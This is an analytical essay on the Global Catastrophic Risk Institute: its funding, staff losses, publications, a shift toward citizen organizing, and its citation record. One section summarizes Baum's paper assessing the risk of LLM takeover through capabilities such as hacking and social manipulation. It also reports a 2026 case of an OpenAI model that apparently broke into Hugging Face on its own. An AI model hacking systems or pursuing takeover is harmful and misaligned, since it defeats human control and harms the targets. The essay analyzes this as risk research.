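The other main funder is easier to follow. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends grants to a few wealthy donors, chiefly the Skype cofounder Jaan Tallinn, and publishes a list of them. Adding up each round shows how GCRI fared against everyone else:

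| Round | Whose money | For GCRI | Whole round | GCRI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, third quarter | The fund's own | $60,000 | $0.9 million | 6.8% |
| 2019, fourth quarter | The fund's own | $30,000 | $0.9 million | 3.3% |
| 2020, first half | Tallinn $90,000, Jed McCaleb $50,000 | $140,000 | $1.8 million | 7.7% |
| 2020, second half | Tallinn | $209,000 | $3.6 million | 5.8% |
| 2021, first half | Tallinn | $48,000 | $9.8 million | 0.5% |
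| 2022, first half | Tallinn | $15,000 | $8.7 million | 0.2% |
| 2024 | Tallinn | $53,000 | $19.9 million | 0.3% |

McCaleb is a cryptocurrency entrepreneur. The grants total $555,000, of which $502,000 came by June 2022. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on GCRI gives a total of nearly $450,000 by that date, which matches the sum without the first grant of $60,000. Whoever compiled the entry may have missed that grant because the fund's list spells the institute's name slightly differently for it.

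The fund recommended nothing for GCRI in the second halves of 2021 and 2022, or at any time in 2023, 2025 or 2026. The list doesn't show who applied, so GCRI may not have applied every time.

These grants could vary widely from one round to the next. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021), the process generally favors projects that at least one adviser is excited to fund, even if the others are not. An applicant can therefore do well in one round because of a single enthusiastic adviser and badly in the next without that person, even if its work is just as good. This may explain GCRI's drop from $209,000 to $48,000, though the fund gives no reason for it.

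### Four ways GCRI was fragile

GCRI depended heavily on very few donors. Among gifts with known amounts, Irlam provided about 74 percent of the money for 2019, and he and Tallinn together provided 92 percent for 2020. Counting gifts from other donors would lower these percentages, but either man could have forced GCRI to cut staff by giving to someone else instead.

GCRI could spend the fund's general support grants on anything, but Irlam's research gifts were restricted to AI. Three of GCRI's seven publications in 2020 were about AI, as were all nine in 2021. GCRI was founded to compare all the catastrophic risks, and it attributed its concentration on AI to Irlam's funding.

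In 2022, GCRI again described its research as heavily focused on AI, thanks to Irlam, but at most one of the nine publications it listed for that year was about AI. The others covered subjects such as volcanoes and asteroids, pandemic refuges, nuclear war and climate change. Some of the AI research may have appeared later, since journals are slow. Restricted funding clearly shaped what GCRI worked on, but Baum and his colleagues still wrote about other risks.

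At the end of 2020, 2021 and 2022, GCRI had enough money for roughly another year. That was respectable by the standards of think tanks, but a year is short for research. The paper on accidental nuclear war had taken more than two years, and a researcher with a year of guaranteed salary has good reason to start looking for another job well before the year ends.

The last weakness was dependence on key people. Fitzgerald had run the advising program when it was largest, and Owe had written or co-written six publications in two years, work that nobody else on a team of four could easily take over. GCRI published eight papers and reports in 2021 and five in 2022, not counting popular articles and forum posts. According to a summary of the 2023 annual report by Live Forever Club, a longevity website, it published two papers that year. The number recovered to five in 2024, even though only Baum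 and Barrett were on staff for most of the year, so GCRI's research depended more on Baum than on the size of the team.

### A hypothetical budget

A made-up institute shows how these weaknesses combine. Suppose it spends $400,000 a year, has $200,000 in reserve, and has three donors:

- Donor A gives $240,000, or 60 percent.
- Donor B gives $100,000, or 25 percent.
- Donor C gives $60,000, or 15 percent.

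A common measure of concentration is the sum of the squared donor shares, which here is 0.60² + 0.25² + 0.15² = 0.445. The index would be 1 with a single donor and 0.333 with three equal donors.

Now suppose Donor A leaves and the institute keeps spending at the same rate:

| | Before A leaves | The day A leaves | Six months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual income | $400,000 | $160,000 | $160,000 |
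| Concentration index | 0.445 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| Reserves | $200,000 | $200,000 | $80,000 |
| Runway if no new money arrives | 6 months | 6 months | 2.4 months |
| Time until reserves run out if B and C keep giving | No shortfall | 10 months | 4 months |

The runway is the same on the day A leaves because it is calculated as if no new money will arrive, but the institute starts losing $20,000 a month. It has ten months to replace A or cut its spending by 60 percent. Nearly all its spending is on salaries, so that cut would mean losing about three of five staff.

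The index can be misleading. If Donor C left instead, it would rise to 0.585, higher than after losing A, even though the institute would lose only 15 percent of its income. A donor assessing a small institute should therefore ask how much income it would lose if its largest funder left, and when that funder's current grant ends.

Restrictions on how grants can be spent make the position worse. If A had given $80,000 of the reserves only for AI research, $120,000 would be available for everything else, enough to cover 3.6 months of the full budget.

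### Why GCRI shrank

In his letter at the end of 2024, Baum blamed himself and a field that preferred work on single risks. He wrote that his recent efforts to strengthen the organization included "a lot of things that I should have done a long time ago", but he didn't name specific mistakes.

Some evidence supports his view of the field. Irlam's research gifts were for AI, and most of the money in Tallinn's 2024 round went to AI groups. But some organizations that worked across risks got much more money than GCRI from the same funder. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which the GCRI affiliate Dave Denkenberger co-founded, studies how to feed people after any catastrophe that ruins harvests. In late 2019 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $10,000 for ALLFED and $30,000 for GCRI, both through the same fiscal sponsor. By the end of 2023, ALLFED's total had reached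 $2.75 million.

The fund gave GCRI very little, but in 2024 it also recommended $424,000 for Global Shield, which promotes policies on global catastrophic risk in general. ALLFED had a concrete problem to solve and Global Shield had a clear policy role, and donors may find such work easier to support than research on how the risks compare. Baum is probably right that his agenda was hard to fund, but working across risks did not by itself put donors off.

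Changes in philanthropy after 2022 are another possible explanation. The cryptocurrency company FTX collapsed in November 2022, along with its charitable arm, which had briefly been a major funder of the field. Nothing suggests that GCRI had depended on FTX, but groups that had would now compete for other donors' money.

The timing doesn't fit that explanation very well, though. GCRI's grants from the fund fell by 77 percent between the second half of 2020 and the first half of 2021, while the round as a whole nearly tripled. This was well before FTX failed, when money in GCRI's field was growing fast.

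The downturn was also uneven. Longterm Wiki, summarizing Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, reports that the grant-maker's assets fell by half and then recovered, and that it gave more than $750 million in 2023, nearly double its previous level. Much of that went to causes such as global health, so the total is a poor measure of funding for catastrophic risk. Still, Tallinn's first round of 2023 totaled about $20 million, none of it for GCRI.

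GCRI's own choices mattered too. It did not replace de Neufville, and it spent much of 2022 considering more public outreach but didn't reach a decision. At the end of that year, GCRI said it wasn't seeking money to expand the team, although it would welcome the chance to do so. Its reserves would have lasted until early 2024 at its existing rate of spending, and longer without two salaries. It therefore doesn't seem to have lost staff at the end of 2022 because it had run out of money.

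GCRI probably shrank for several reasons. It lost most of its flexible funding in 2021 and used its reserves to keep going. When people left for other work, it had no new large donor and no firm plan for replacing the staff it lost. FTX's collapse may then have made recovery harder. Baum's acceptance of responsibility seems fair on this account, but even a better manager would have struggled to keep five people employed on such uncertain income.

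### How two other small institutes managed

The Center on Long-Term Risk in London studies how to prevent advanced AI from causing suffering on a vast scale. In late 2022, it had about six months of runway and had already cut its budget. Its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* (2022) set a minimum goal of nine months of runway and a main goal of twelve.

The Center on Long-Term Risk recovered in 2023. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1.3 million for it in the first half of that year, and it ended the year with a surplus of about £1 million. According to its *Annual report and financial statements*, it had income of £2.3 million in 2024, unrestricted reserves of £2.5 million, and a policy of keeping at least three months' expenses in its own bank accounts. When the trustees approved the accounts in October 2025, it had more than twelve months of reserves, including money that other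 organizations held for it.

The Center on Long-Term Risk lost staff despite its funding. Its executive director stepped down in January 2025, and one of the two leaders who replaced him left in August. The center reported that staff departures had significantly affected its work on building a research community. It had promoted both new leaders from within and hired a researcher from its summer fellowship, whereas GCRI had nobody left to promote by 2024.

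The Odyssean Institute, a British charity founded to study existential and global catastrophic risk, is closer to GCRI in size but much poorer. Its income was £54,416 in the year to March 2025, according to its *Trustees' Annual Report*. Its team of part-time staff and volunteers reached 12 in December and settled at about eight, and its wages totalled £24,299.

Three donors gave roughly equal amounts and provided nearly all the money, so its concentration index was about 0.32, better than the hypothetical institute's. But two-thirds of the income was restricted. It ended the year with £32,148 in cash, enough for more than 14 months at that year's rate of spending if all of it could be used freely. Only £4,691 was unrestricted, enough for about two months. The trustees' report gives reserves of £8,230, but the accounts list that sum as restricted.

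The institute had also hoped to hold a citizens' assembly in West Africa but dropped the idea when it could not raise the money. It stayed open by doing work that donors would fund, much as GCRI did with AI. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $79,000 for the institute.

Both British institutes publish accounts because they are registered charities. Anyone can check their reserves and, for the Odyssean Institute, work out each donor's share. GCRI has no public accounts of its own, so its donors can't check these figures for GCRI.

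### When a university closes an institute

The Future of Humanity Institute, which belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy and had far more money than GCRI, closed on 16 April 2024. According to the institute, the faculty imposed a freeze on the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the contracts of its remaining staff. This is only one side of the dispute, but a shortage of willing donors was clearly not the main problem. Open Philanthropy lists a grant of $3,121,861 for the institute's research scholars programs in 2021, and an earlier Open Philanthropy funding package was partly for hiring and keeping staff.

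An institute inside a university can't spend donations on new researchers if the university won't let it hire them. Leaving would mean giving up its name, its academic posts and perhaps its building. GCRI's sponsor also controls its money, but GCRI could move to another sponsor, as it had done before.

Some of the people at Oxford left before the Future of Humanity Institute closed. GovAI, which began as part of the institute, became independent in 2021 and has since grown far larger than GCRI, so leaving a prestigious university evidently didn't stop it from raising money or hiring.

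### The case for low fixed costs

GCRI could shrink from five people to one without breaking a lease or selling anything. It could pay collaborators by the project, so its spending fell when people left. During the pandemic, GCRI pointed out that it was not paying rent on office space it couldn't use.

Low costs also let GCRI survive on gifts that would barely matter to a larger institute, and wait several years for a better funder. Tallinn's $53,000 in 2024 left about $49,600 after the sponsor's 6.5 percent fee. That would have paid for only six weeks of GCRI's work at its 2021 rate of spending, but it would have paid one person for roughly six months at the 2018 rate of about $93,000 per full-time worker.

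Low costs are a good argument for starting small and avoiding an office, but a weaker one for staying small, because they don't protect an institute from losing its staff. GCRI's website, publications and name survived the departures of 2021 to 2024, but the people who had run its advising program, communications and ethics research were gone. By the end of 2024, GCRI could probably have survived losing any one donor, at least for a while, but it could not have survived losing Baum.

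## 2025 and 2026: one core staff member and a turn toward citizen politics

Baum kept running GCRI after Barrett left and was still its executive director in July 2026. His personal website mentions no new colleagues on the core team, so he was probably still its only member. Even so, four co-authors worked with him on a report about militaries, outside experts wrote for a symposium, and the advising program reached its seventh year.

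At the end of 2024, Baum wrote in GCRI's annual report that being small at least brought "heightened agility", and that much of his recent work on the organization should become visible during 2025. One change was a new website, gcri.org, which Baum gave as the institute's address in his CV that May. GCRI expected the old site, which carried its annual reports and the summaries of its advising program, to go offline soon. Donors could lose much of the public record if GCRI didn't copy these documents to the new site, because GCRI's self-published work, unlike its journal articles, stays online only if GCRI maintains it.

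### Fewer journal papers, more commentary

Baum (2026) lists 15 new pieces of work dated from April 2025 to August 2026:

| Type | 2025 | 2026, to August | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-published series | 2 | 5 | Democracy and global catastrophic risk |
| AI commentaries | 1 | 2 | The state of AI risk and policy |
| War commentaries | 0 | 2 | Ukraine and Iran |
| Symposium | 0 | 1 | World peace (March 2026) |
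| Research report | 0 | 1 | Militaries (August 2026) |
| New journal paper | 0 | 1 | The future of the cosmos (*Futures*, April 2026) |
| Total | 3 | 12 | |

Two more of Baum's journal papers carry a 2025 date, but they came out online in 2024 and GCRI counted them that year.

Journal papers made up four of GCRI's five publications in 2024 but only one of the 15 since. GCRI's division of effort has probably changed less, because a research paper can take as long as several commentaries, and Baum may have other papers under review. GCRI counted a paper on the value of diversity among its 2024 publications, but Baum still listed it as forthcoming in 2026.

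The new *Futures* paper suits a journal well because nobody has to act on its proposal soon. Baum proposes that if humanity ever gains the power to remake the cosmos, it should keep Earth and its surroundings roughly as they are and transform the rest in some morally desirable way. By contrast, his article on the Iran war, which he published in March 2026 as a lesson in bad high-stakes decision-making, would have been much less useful after a year or two of review.

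The report on militaries is closest to GCRI's original aim of studying how the risks connect. It covers the effects of military research, environmental damage, activity in space and disaster management, as well as the use of force. Baum's four co-authors have backgrounds in military affairs and international security, so they could catch some of the mistakes that referees would otherwise look for.

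The case for self-publishing is weaker for the series on democracy. In *Bio*, Baum describes his research "circa 2026" as engaging with political science, which is not his own field. GCRI's political scientist, Robert de Neufville, left in 2021. The articles cover large subjects, including political corruption, government procedure and the decline of public participation. One proposes "democratic welfarism" as the successor to the New Deal and neoliberalism. Referees help most when an author is new to a field. Baum could submit at least one article to a political science journal, preferably the June 2026 comparison of policy campaigns with and without significant citizen participation, because his wider argument depends on it.

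### A seven-part test for AI takeover

GCRI's most important recent journal paper shows the drawbacks slow publication can have. *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* (Baum, 2024) examines whether systems like ChatGPT, which produce text in response to a user's request, could take over the world and cause a catastrophe. It compares seven characteristics an AI might need for a takeover with what the models of the time could do. The first six come from Bostrom's 2014 book on superintelligence.

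| Characteristic | What the AI would do | What Baum found |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Increase its own abilities | Models had improved themselves, but only in narrow areas such as coding |
| Strategizing | Plan toward distant goals against intelligent opponents | Models did badly on basic planning tasks |
| Social manipulation | Get people to help it, knowingly or not | Models could deceive people, but they also made things up |
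| Hacking | Exploit security flaws for its own ends | Models were useful tools for human hackers |
| Technology research | Invent technologies that give it power over people | Models helped human scientists but sometimes invented false science |
| Economic productivity | Earn money or make human workers unnecessary | Models could raise productivity, but their developers were losing money |
| Dangerous goals | Pursue something that leads to takeover and catastrophe | Unresolved |

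Baum thought strategizing was arguably the most important of the capabilities. In one test he cited, researchers asked GPT-4 for a sentence that still made sense with its words reversed, as "Alice likes Bob" does. GPT-4 offered "We need both to survive", which doesn't make sense in reverse ("Survive to both need we").

The test leads to a very simple model:

*R* = *P*T × *P*K

*R* is the risk of a takeover catastrophe. *P*T is the probability that the AI can take over, which depends on the first six characteristics. *P*K is the probability of a catastrophe if it can, which depends on the AI's goals. Baum did not quantify either probability because he thought the uncertainty was too great.

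On his website, Baum now summarizes the paper as finding that models fall short on all seven characteristics, but in the paper he concluded this only for the first six. On the seventh, goals, he gave arguments both ways. A model that tries to pick the best next piece of text might pick better if it controlled all the world's resources. But it might also have no concept of a world outside its text, so it wouldn't aim to take over. Baum doubted that this was much comfort, since a model with so little awareness probably couldn't take over anyway, and one with more awareness might have dangerous goals.

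The paper is therefore reassuring almost entirely because *P*T is low, reflecting the models' limited abilities. If greater awareness of the world raises both probabilities, the risk can also grow faster than the abilities do. In a hypothetical example, if *P*T rises fivefold, from 1 percent to 5 percent, and *P*K doubles from 20 percent to 40 percent, the risk rises tenfold, from 0.2 percent to 2 percent.

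Baum concluded that the models of the time had a low, perhaps very low, probability of being able to take over. He thought extreme measures were probably unwarranted. For example, using airstrikes to enforce a worldwide ban on new models could increase the risk of nuclear war. GCRI aims to point out such connections between risks. Baum recommended watching for improvements in the capabilities on his list, which could justify stronger measures such as a halt to further development.

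### How quickly the paper aged

Baum's paper draws some of its main evidence from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and many of the studies it cites date from 2022 and 2023. The paper was available by early July 2024, and the journal *Risk Analysis* printed it in its April 2025 issue, two years after GPT-4's release.

The journal was only partly to blame. Anyone could read the paper online about nine months before it appeared in print, and Baum has not published the date he submitted it. Publishing in a journal also got him comments from an editor and two anonymous referees. The bigger problem is that a journal article stays the same while the models improve. A reader in 2026 will see that "current" models struggle with planning and may not realize that "current" means GPT-4.

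Baum has kept his views more current through self-published commentaries. The first came out in April 2025, the same month as the printed paper. According to Baum's own summaries, he covered:

- **April 2025:** the sharp disagreement among experts, and his skepticism about takeover because of the "bags of heuristics" theory, on which a language model is a large collection of narrow rules of thumb.
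- **April 2026:** mixed progress on AI over the previous year, and a strategy that allows for difficult political realities in the United States.
- **July 2026:** recent AI cybersecurity incidents and the US policy response.

In mid-2026 he still considered an imminent takeover unlikely, with "some worrying uncertainty".

The input that has changed most is hacking. In 2024, Baum was not more worried about it mainly because people were using the models as tools, and the models did not seem able to carry out operations by themselves. Gardels writes in *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition* that in July 2026 a new OpenAI model "went rogue by its own reasoning" and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

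The break-in is also evidence about strategizing, because the model had to work toward a goal against a company's defenses. It is weaker evidence about dangerous goals, because breaking into one company's systems is much less ambitious than trying to run the world. However, Baum had warned that catastrophe could be a byproduct of an ordinary goal.

Other capabilities have improved too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Axios that models were "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities" (*Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026). Altman has an interest in making his products sound impressive, but he also admitted that his company was in "unknown waters".

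Baum's findings from 2024 are no longer a good guide to how far the models of late 2026 are from being able to take over the world, although none of this shows that they could. The theory behind his skepticism in 2025 is also less comforting now, because a collection of rules of thumb can evidently be good enough to break into a company's computers.

The test has held up better than the results. Baum could score the latest models on all seven characteristics once a year, in a short table showing what has changed and what would change his mind. This would take one person a few weeks at most and provide some of the monitoring he recommended.

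### From nonpartisan advice to citizen organizing

Baum's other change of direction concerns how GCRI should try to influence policy. In 2021, GCRI issued a statement on the January 6 attack on the US Capitol and held many private conversations about how people in its field should deal with party politics. GCRI thought an institute couldn't ignore the parties' policies, because they can affect the risk of catastrophe. But it also thought that taking sides can make an institute's outreach less effective, and that officials often expect outside analysts to be nonpartisan. It concluded that nonpartisanship was still important, and that it could discuss politically sensitive subjects if it did so thoughtfully and respectfully. It also pointed out that people with very different political views had made important contributions to reducing the risks.

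In July 2026, as the United States turned 250, Baum argued that this kind of work was seriously flawed because experts like him mostly give politically neutral advice directly to officials. He wrote that this "cuts ordinary citizens out of the policy process" and means that nobody has built the political strength to push back when officials go wrong. He concluded that his own career had in some respects contributed to the decline of democracy.

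He wants experts to help organize citizens instead. Organized citizens can elect better politicians, press them to vote for better policies and help put those policies into practice. Experts would still be useful, because the results depend on what the citizens fight for.

What happened to the NIST framework, which Barrett worked on, partly supports Baum's argument. No large group of citizens had ever asked for the framework, so when the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, there was no obvious group to defend them.

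But a public campaign is unlikely to demand that NIST change "use" to "use (or abuse or misuse)". Somebody had to read the drafts closely and suggest better wording, and officials were probably more willing to listen because Barrett and his colleagues weren't campaigning against them. Baum's criticism is therefore a stronger argument against relying only on expert advice than against giving it.

Baum has not entirely abandoned nonpartisanship. An institute can help citizens organize without supporting a party, and he traces many of America's problems to changes in political culture around the 1970s, long before the current administration. But he also calls the Trump administration "a major problem", which many of its supporters will not consider neutral. The letter is on his personal website rather than GCRI's, but that distinction means little when the institute's core team is one person.

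### How well his examples support him

Baum's first example is the movement for nuclear arms control in the 1980s. He credits it with helping to end the Cold War and says it may have prevented a large-scale nuclear war. The first claim is plausible, although Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms and the Soviet Union's economic troubles were also important. The second is almost impossible to check. GCRI's 2013 model put the risk of accidental nuclear war at an average of 2 percent per year. At that rate, the chance of getting through ten years without one is e^(−0.2), or about 82 percent, so the absence of a war in the 1980s is very weak evidence that the protesters prevented one.

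Baum argues that climate advocates fell short in the 2010s with a narrow insider strategy and then succeeded after engaging the grassroots. He doesn't name the policies, but he may be thinking of the emissions trading bill that failed in the Senate in 2010 and the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022. The 2022 law passed the Senate only on the vice president's tie-breaking vote, so grassroots groups could have been decisive if they helped elect even one of the senators who voted for it, and they may well have. Grassroots support may make a policy harder to reverse, but it didn't stop Congress from cutting back many of the law's clean energy tax credits in July 2025.

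Data centers are his best example, because the link between protest and result is often direct. A petition in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped a proposed data center, according to *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Some towns have had to move meetings about data centers outdoors to fit everyone. PauseAI, which campaigns against the risk of human extinction from AI, drew only about 300 people to its largest protest, in London in February 2026.

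This comparison also shows a difficulty for Baum, since far more people turned out over a data center in their own town than over the risk GCRI studies. Stopping one data center may only move it somewhere else, and a movement about electricity bills or noise could slow AI development without making AI any safer. Baum seems aware of this. In January 2026 he wrote about research finding that many Americans already consider the status quo catastrophic, and people who feel that way may not respond to a warning that things could get worse. He hopes to work on improving ordinary people's lives and reducing catastrophic risk together.

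Citizen organizing can also strengthen bad policies. He gives the example of public opposition to nuclear power, which he thinks has done harm and rests on misperceptions about the risks of different energy sources.

Three successes and one harmful campaign are not enough to show that organizing usually works. Baum would also need to count the movements that drew large crowds but changed nothing, and the insider efforts that succeeded quietly.

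### Who should do the organizing

One could reply to Baum that analysis and organizing need different institutions. Organizers have to recruit members, keep them involved for years and settle on a few simple demands, while researchers have to follow the evidence even when it weakens those demands. If GCRI campaigned against data centers and then found that they had little effect on catastrophic risk, it would have a strong reason to keep quiet. GCRI could also lose officials' trust by campaigning, a risk it recognized in 2021. One person in New York also can't build a national membership organization while writing reports on militaries and the cosmos.

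GCRI is a project of SEE, a public charity under Section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. Such charities may not support or oppose candidates for public office, so GCRI can't help elect the "better politicians" Baum has in mind, although he is free to do so as a private citizen. Charities may lobby for or against legislation as long as this isn't a substantial part of their work. They can instead choose to follow a fixed spending limit, which for a charity as large as SEE is $1 million a year. No more than $250,000 of that can go toward urging the public to contact legislators. Because GCRI is legally part of SEE, it would share these limits with SEE's other projects.

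The rules still allow GCRI to publish research on a policy, criticize an administration's actions and teach people how to take part in local government. Petitioning a zoning board about a data center usually doesn't count as lobbying, because the board is not a legislature. Groups that want to lobby heavily or back candidates often set up a separate organization under Section 501(c)(4), whose donors can't deduct their gifts.

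The reply is convincing about what GCRI should do, but it doesn't fully answer Baum. If researchers talk only to officials and organizers never hear from researchers, good policies will still lack defenders and campaigns may still pick the wrong targets. Baum asks experts to contribute to organizing, which doesn't require GCRI to lead it. A group already fighting a data center might want to know which safety conditions to demand if the project goes ahead, and GCRI could help with that in a few phone calls.

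## Citations and policy references up to 2026: how they are counted and what they show

GCRI doesn't appear to have a public citation total. The closest substitute is Seth Baum's own record, because he wrote or co-wrote 56 of the 62 main academic works on GCRI's older publications page, which ends in 2024. In June 2026 his work had about 1,500 or 2,500 citations, depending on which citations are counted.

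### Why citation totals differ

A citation database collects documents and matches each entry in their reference lists to the right publication where possible. Google Scholar crawls the web for journal articles, conference papers, books, working papers and government reports. Scopus, owned by the publisher Elsevier, mostly covers journals and conference proceedings and counts only citations from publications it covers. OpenAlex is a free catalog of scholarly works that anyone can download.

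Doemeland and Trevino (2014), in *Which World Bank Reports Are Widely Read?*, used Google Scholar because the scholarly databases leave out government and think tank publications. They noted that Google Scholar can count two versions of one working paper separately and can lose track of a report republished under a new title.

Suppose 20 journal articles, five working papers and three government reports cite a paper, and one of the working papers is online in two versions. Scopus would find at most 20 citations, while Google Scholar might find 29 by counting both versions.

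Matching citations to papers also goes wrong. Rankless' *Seth D. Baum*, a profile that uses OpenAlex data, has an entry for GCRI's 2013 paper on accidental nuclear war with one citation, while Exaly's *Seth D Baum* (2024), from another website that compiles citations, lists 53 for the same paper. OpenAlex probably has more than one record of the paper and attaches most of the citations to a different one.

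Shared names can also cause citations to be miscounted. The reference list in the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) includes a 1973 study, co-written by an "S. Baum", of how the United States and the Soviet Union might recover economically from a nuclear attack. Seth Baum might have written on that subject, but he was born in 1980.

### The h-index

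A citation total can be high because of one heavily cited paper. The h-index limits this effect. It is the largest number *h* for which an author has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each.

If an author's five papers have 30, 12, 4, 3 and 1 citations, the author's h-index is 3, because at least three papers have three or more citations each, but there aren't four with four or more. It would still be 3 if the top paper had 300 citations. The index therefore reflects steady output and is a poor measure of an author's best work. It also never falls, even if people stop reading the author.

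Exaly gives Baum an h-index of 21, but its own list has 23 papers with at least 24 citations each, so the correct figure is 23.

### What the counts show for GCRI

| Date of count | Service | Papers | Citations | Stated h-index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Exaly | 58 | 1,340 | 21 |
| April 2025 | Rankless | 80 | 1,200 indexed | — |
| December 2025 | Rankless | 82 | 1,300 indexed | — |
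| June 2026 | Rankless | 83 | 2,500 in all, 1,500 indexed | 22 |

Rankless counts a citation as indexed only if the citing paper has itself been cited by other papers. This excludes some obscure work, but also most new papers, which nobody has had time to cite. Indexed citations rose by about a quarter in the 14 months to June 2026. The real growth could be somewhat different, because the totals are round numbers and OpenAlex revises its records. Still, researchers were clearly using Baum's work even as he published fewer journal papers.

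All these totals include papers unrelated to GCRI. Exaly's list is the most useful for separating them because it gives a figure for each paper. Thirteen papers from 2012 or earlier, before GCRI's own list of academic work begins, together had 345 citations. They cover subjects such as climate ethics and contact with extraterrestrials. One of them, a 2011 survey of experts on when AI would reach human level, had 88 citations and was Baum's second most cited paper.

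The other 45 entries all appear on GCRI's publications page. They have 994 citations, or 74 percent of the total, and an h-index of 19. The dividing line is a little arbitrary, since Baum must have started some of the 2013 papers earlier. The count also leaves out citations to GCRI work that Baum didn't write, such as Grant Wilson's law articles, and to a few papers that Exaly missed.

These were the most cited GCRI papers in February 2024:

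| Paper | Year | Citations | Authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence, systemic risks, and sustainability | 2021 | 122 | Victor Galaz and 14 others, including Baum |
| On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence | 2017 | 66 | Baum |
| Social choice ethics in artificial intelligence | 2020 | 57 | Baum |
| Analyzing and reducing the risks of inadvertent nuclear war | 2013 | 53 | Barrett, Baum and Hostetler |
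| Double catastrophe (climate engineering and societal collapse) | 2013 | 47 | Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra |
| Adaptation to and recovery from global catastrophe | 2013 | 46 | Maher and Baum |
| Long-term trajectories of human civilization | 2019 | 44 | Baum and 13 others |
| Resilience to global food supply catastrophes | 2015 | 44 | Baum, Denkenberger and three others |

GCRI can claim only a small part of the credit for the most-cited paper, because Galaz led it and Baum was the seventh of 15 authors. The paper had 221 citations by June 2026, according to Rankless, and makes up a growing share of Baum's total. Without it, the GCRI papers would still have had 872 citations in 2024, and their h-index would have been 18 instead of 19.

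The five most cited papers account for 35 percent of the 994 citations and the top ten for 56 percent, which is fairly well spread for an institute of this size. The dependence on Baum is more serious. The count includes only papers he wrote or co-wrote, and those he wrote alone also account for 35 percent of the citations.

The figures are less encouraging about GCRI's original plan to study all the risks together. Papers on AI have 47 percent of the citations. *Towards an integrated assessment of global catastrophic risk*, which set out that plan, had four in June 2026. Its citations, too, could be split across several records, but four is very low for what *Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk and AI with Seth Baum*, a talk announcement from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), calls GCRI's "flagship" project. Other researchers seem to have found GCRI's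 studies of particular problems more useful than its plan for comparing them.

### Citations from outside the field

A citation from an agricultural scientist or a political scientist is better evidence of reach than one from a colleague who already follows GCRI's work. Nobody appears to have published a count that separates the two kinds of citation.

Rankless sorts Baum's citations by the subject of the citing work, with 401 from sociology and political science, 336 from safety research and 316 from astronomy and astrophysics. These figures suggest that many of his readers are outside the field, but the labels are unreliable. Rankless files 34 of his 83 papers under space science and extraterrestrial life, far more than he has written on space. The software seems to put papers about the future of civilization there too. Many of the astronomy citations are probably for work he did before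 GCRI.

Exaly counts 817 authors who have cited Baum, so his citations come from more than a few dozen friends. But many of them may have cited him only once, in a list with ten other papers.

A better check would be to draw 100 citing papers at random and record whether each was written by Baum himself, a past co-author, someone at another institute that studies catastrophic risk, or someone else. This would take a few days and show more about GCRI's reach than a higher citation count would.

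### The 2025 review of the field

Jehn and colleagues carried out the first systematic study of who publishes on catastrophic and existential risk and how their work fits together. They worked in four steps:

1. In July 2024 they searched OpenAlex for documents containing "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk". They found 3,437.
2. They linked documents that cite the same references, a method known as bibliographic coupling.
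3. Software grouped the linked documents into clusters. Roughly half of the 3,437 had little or no overlap with the rest and dropped out.
4. The researchers read titles and abstracts and removed clusters on other subjects, such as those that used "existential risk" for the danger an illness poses to a patient. This left 1,105 documents in ten clusters.

The linking step gives less weight to widely cited references. Each shared reference adds 1/n to the strength of the link between two papers, where n is the number of times the reference appears in the dataset. If two papers share a reference that appears twice and another that appears 50 times, the strength of their link is 1/2 + 1/50 = 0.52. This weighting is sensible because two papers that both cite Nick Bostrom may have little else in common.

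Five of the ten clusters deal with particular dangers or technologies: AI, pandemics, climate change, new biotechnologies, and transhumanism (the use of technology to enhance human beings). The other five cover the field's foundations, food security and resilience, governance, ways to manage and reduce risks, and how people reason about them. About a quarter of each year's publications focus on AI.

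Baum and Dave Denkenberger, one of GCRI's early affiliates, published more of the documents in this review than anyone else. Baum is the dominant author in the foundations cluster, which covers definitions, methods and the ethics of the long-term future. Jehn and colleagues also name GCRI as one of four key institutions, alongside CSER, ALLFED and the Future of Humanity Institute. Each of the other three had far more money than GCRI at some point.

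Jehn and colleagues point out that publishing the most is different from having the most influence. By citations and OpenAlex's relevance score, the most prominent works they found were Bostrom's 2002 paper, the 2008 book he edited with Milan Ćirković, and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. Nothing by GCRI was in that group.

The best evidence for GCRI's influence is in the food security cluster. Jehn and colleagues trace most of the cluster's later work to two publications from 2015, one of which is the GCRI paper on food supply catastrophes. Its 44 citations don't set it apart from the paper on long-term trajectories, but it helped start research on how to feed people if the sun dims or the power grid fails. ALLFED has since taken that research much further than GCRI could have.

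The reviewers are insiders, so their findings call for some caution. Five of the nine work at ALLFED or CSER. Denkenberger co-founded ALLFED and co-wrote both papers the review treats as foundational for food security, and Baum sits on CSER's advisory board. These ties shouldn't affect a count of documents, but they could affect the choice of which papers founded a cluster, since that takes judgment.

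### What the concentration means

A small group of authors wrote most of the work in the foundations and food security clusters. This concentration makes it easier for a tiny institute to be prominent, since the field produces only about 150 documents a year and Baum could become one of its two most prolific authors. It also makes the field fragile, because the foundations cluster would lose its most productive author if Baum stopped writing.

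Concentration can also weaken criticism of research, because people who read the same papers and referee one another's articles may share blind spots. About 75 percent of the authors are men, including all ten of the most prolific. Authors in the United States and United Kingdom contribute around 60 percent of the publications.

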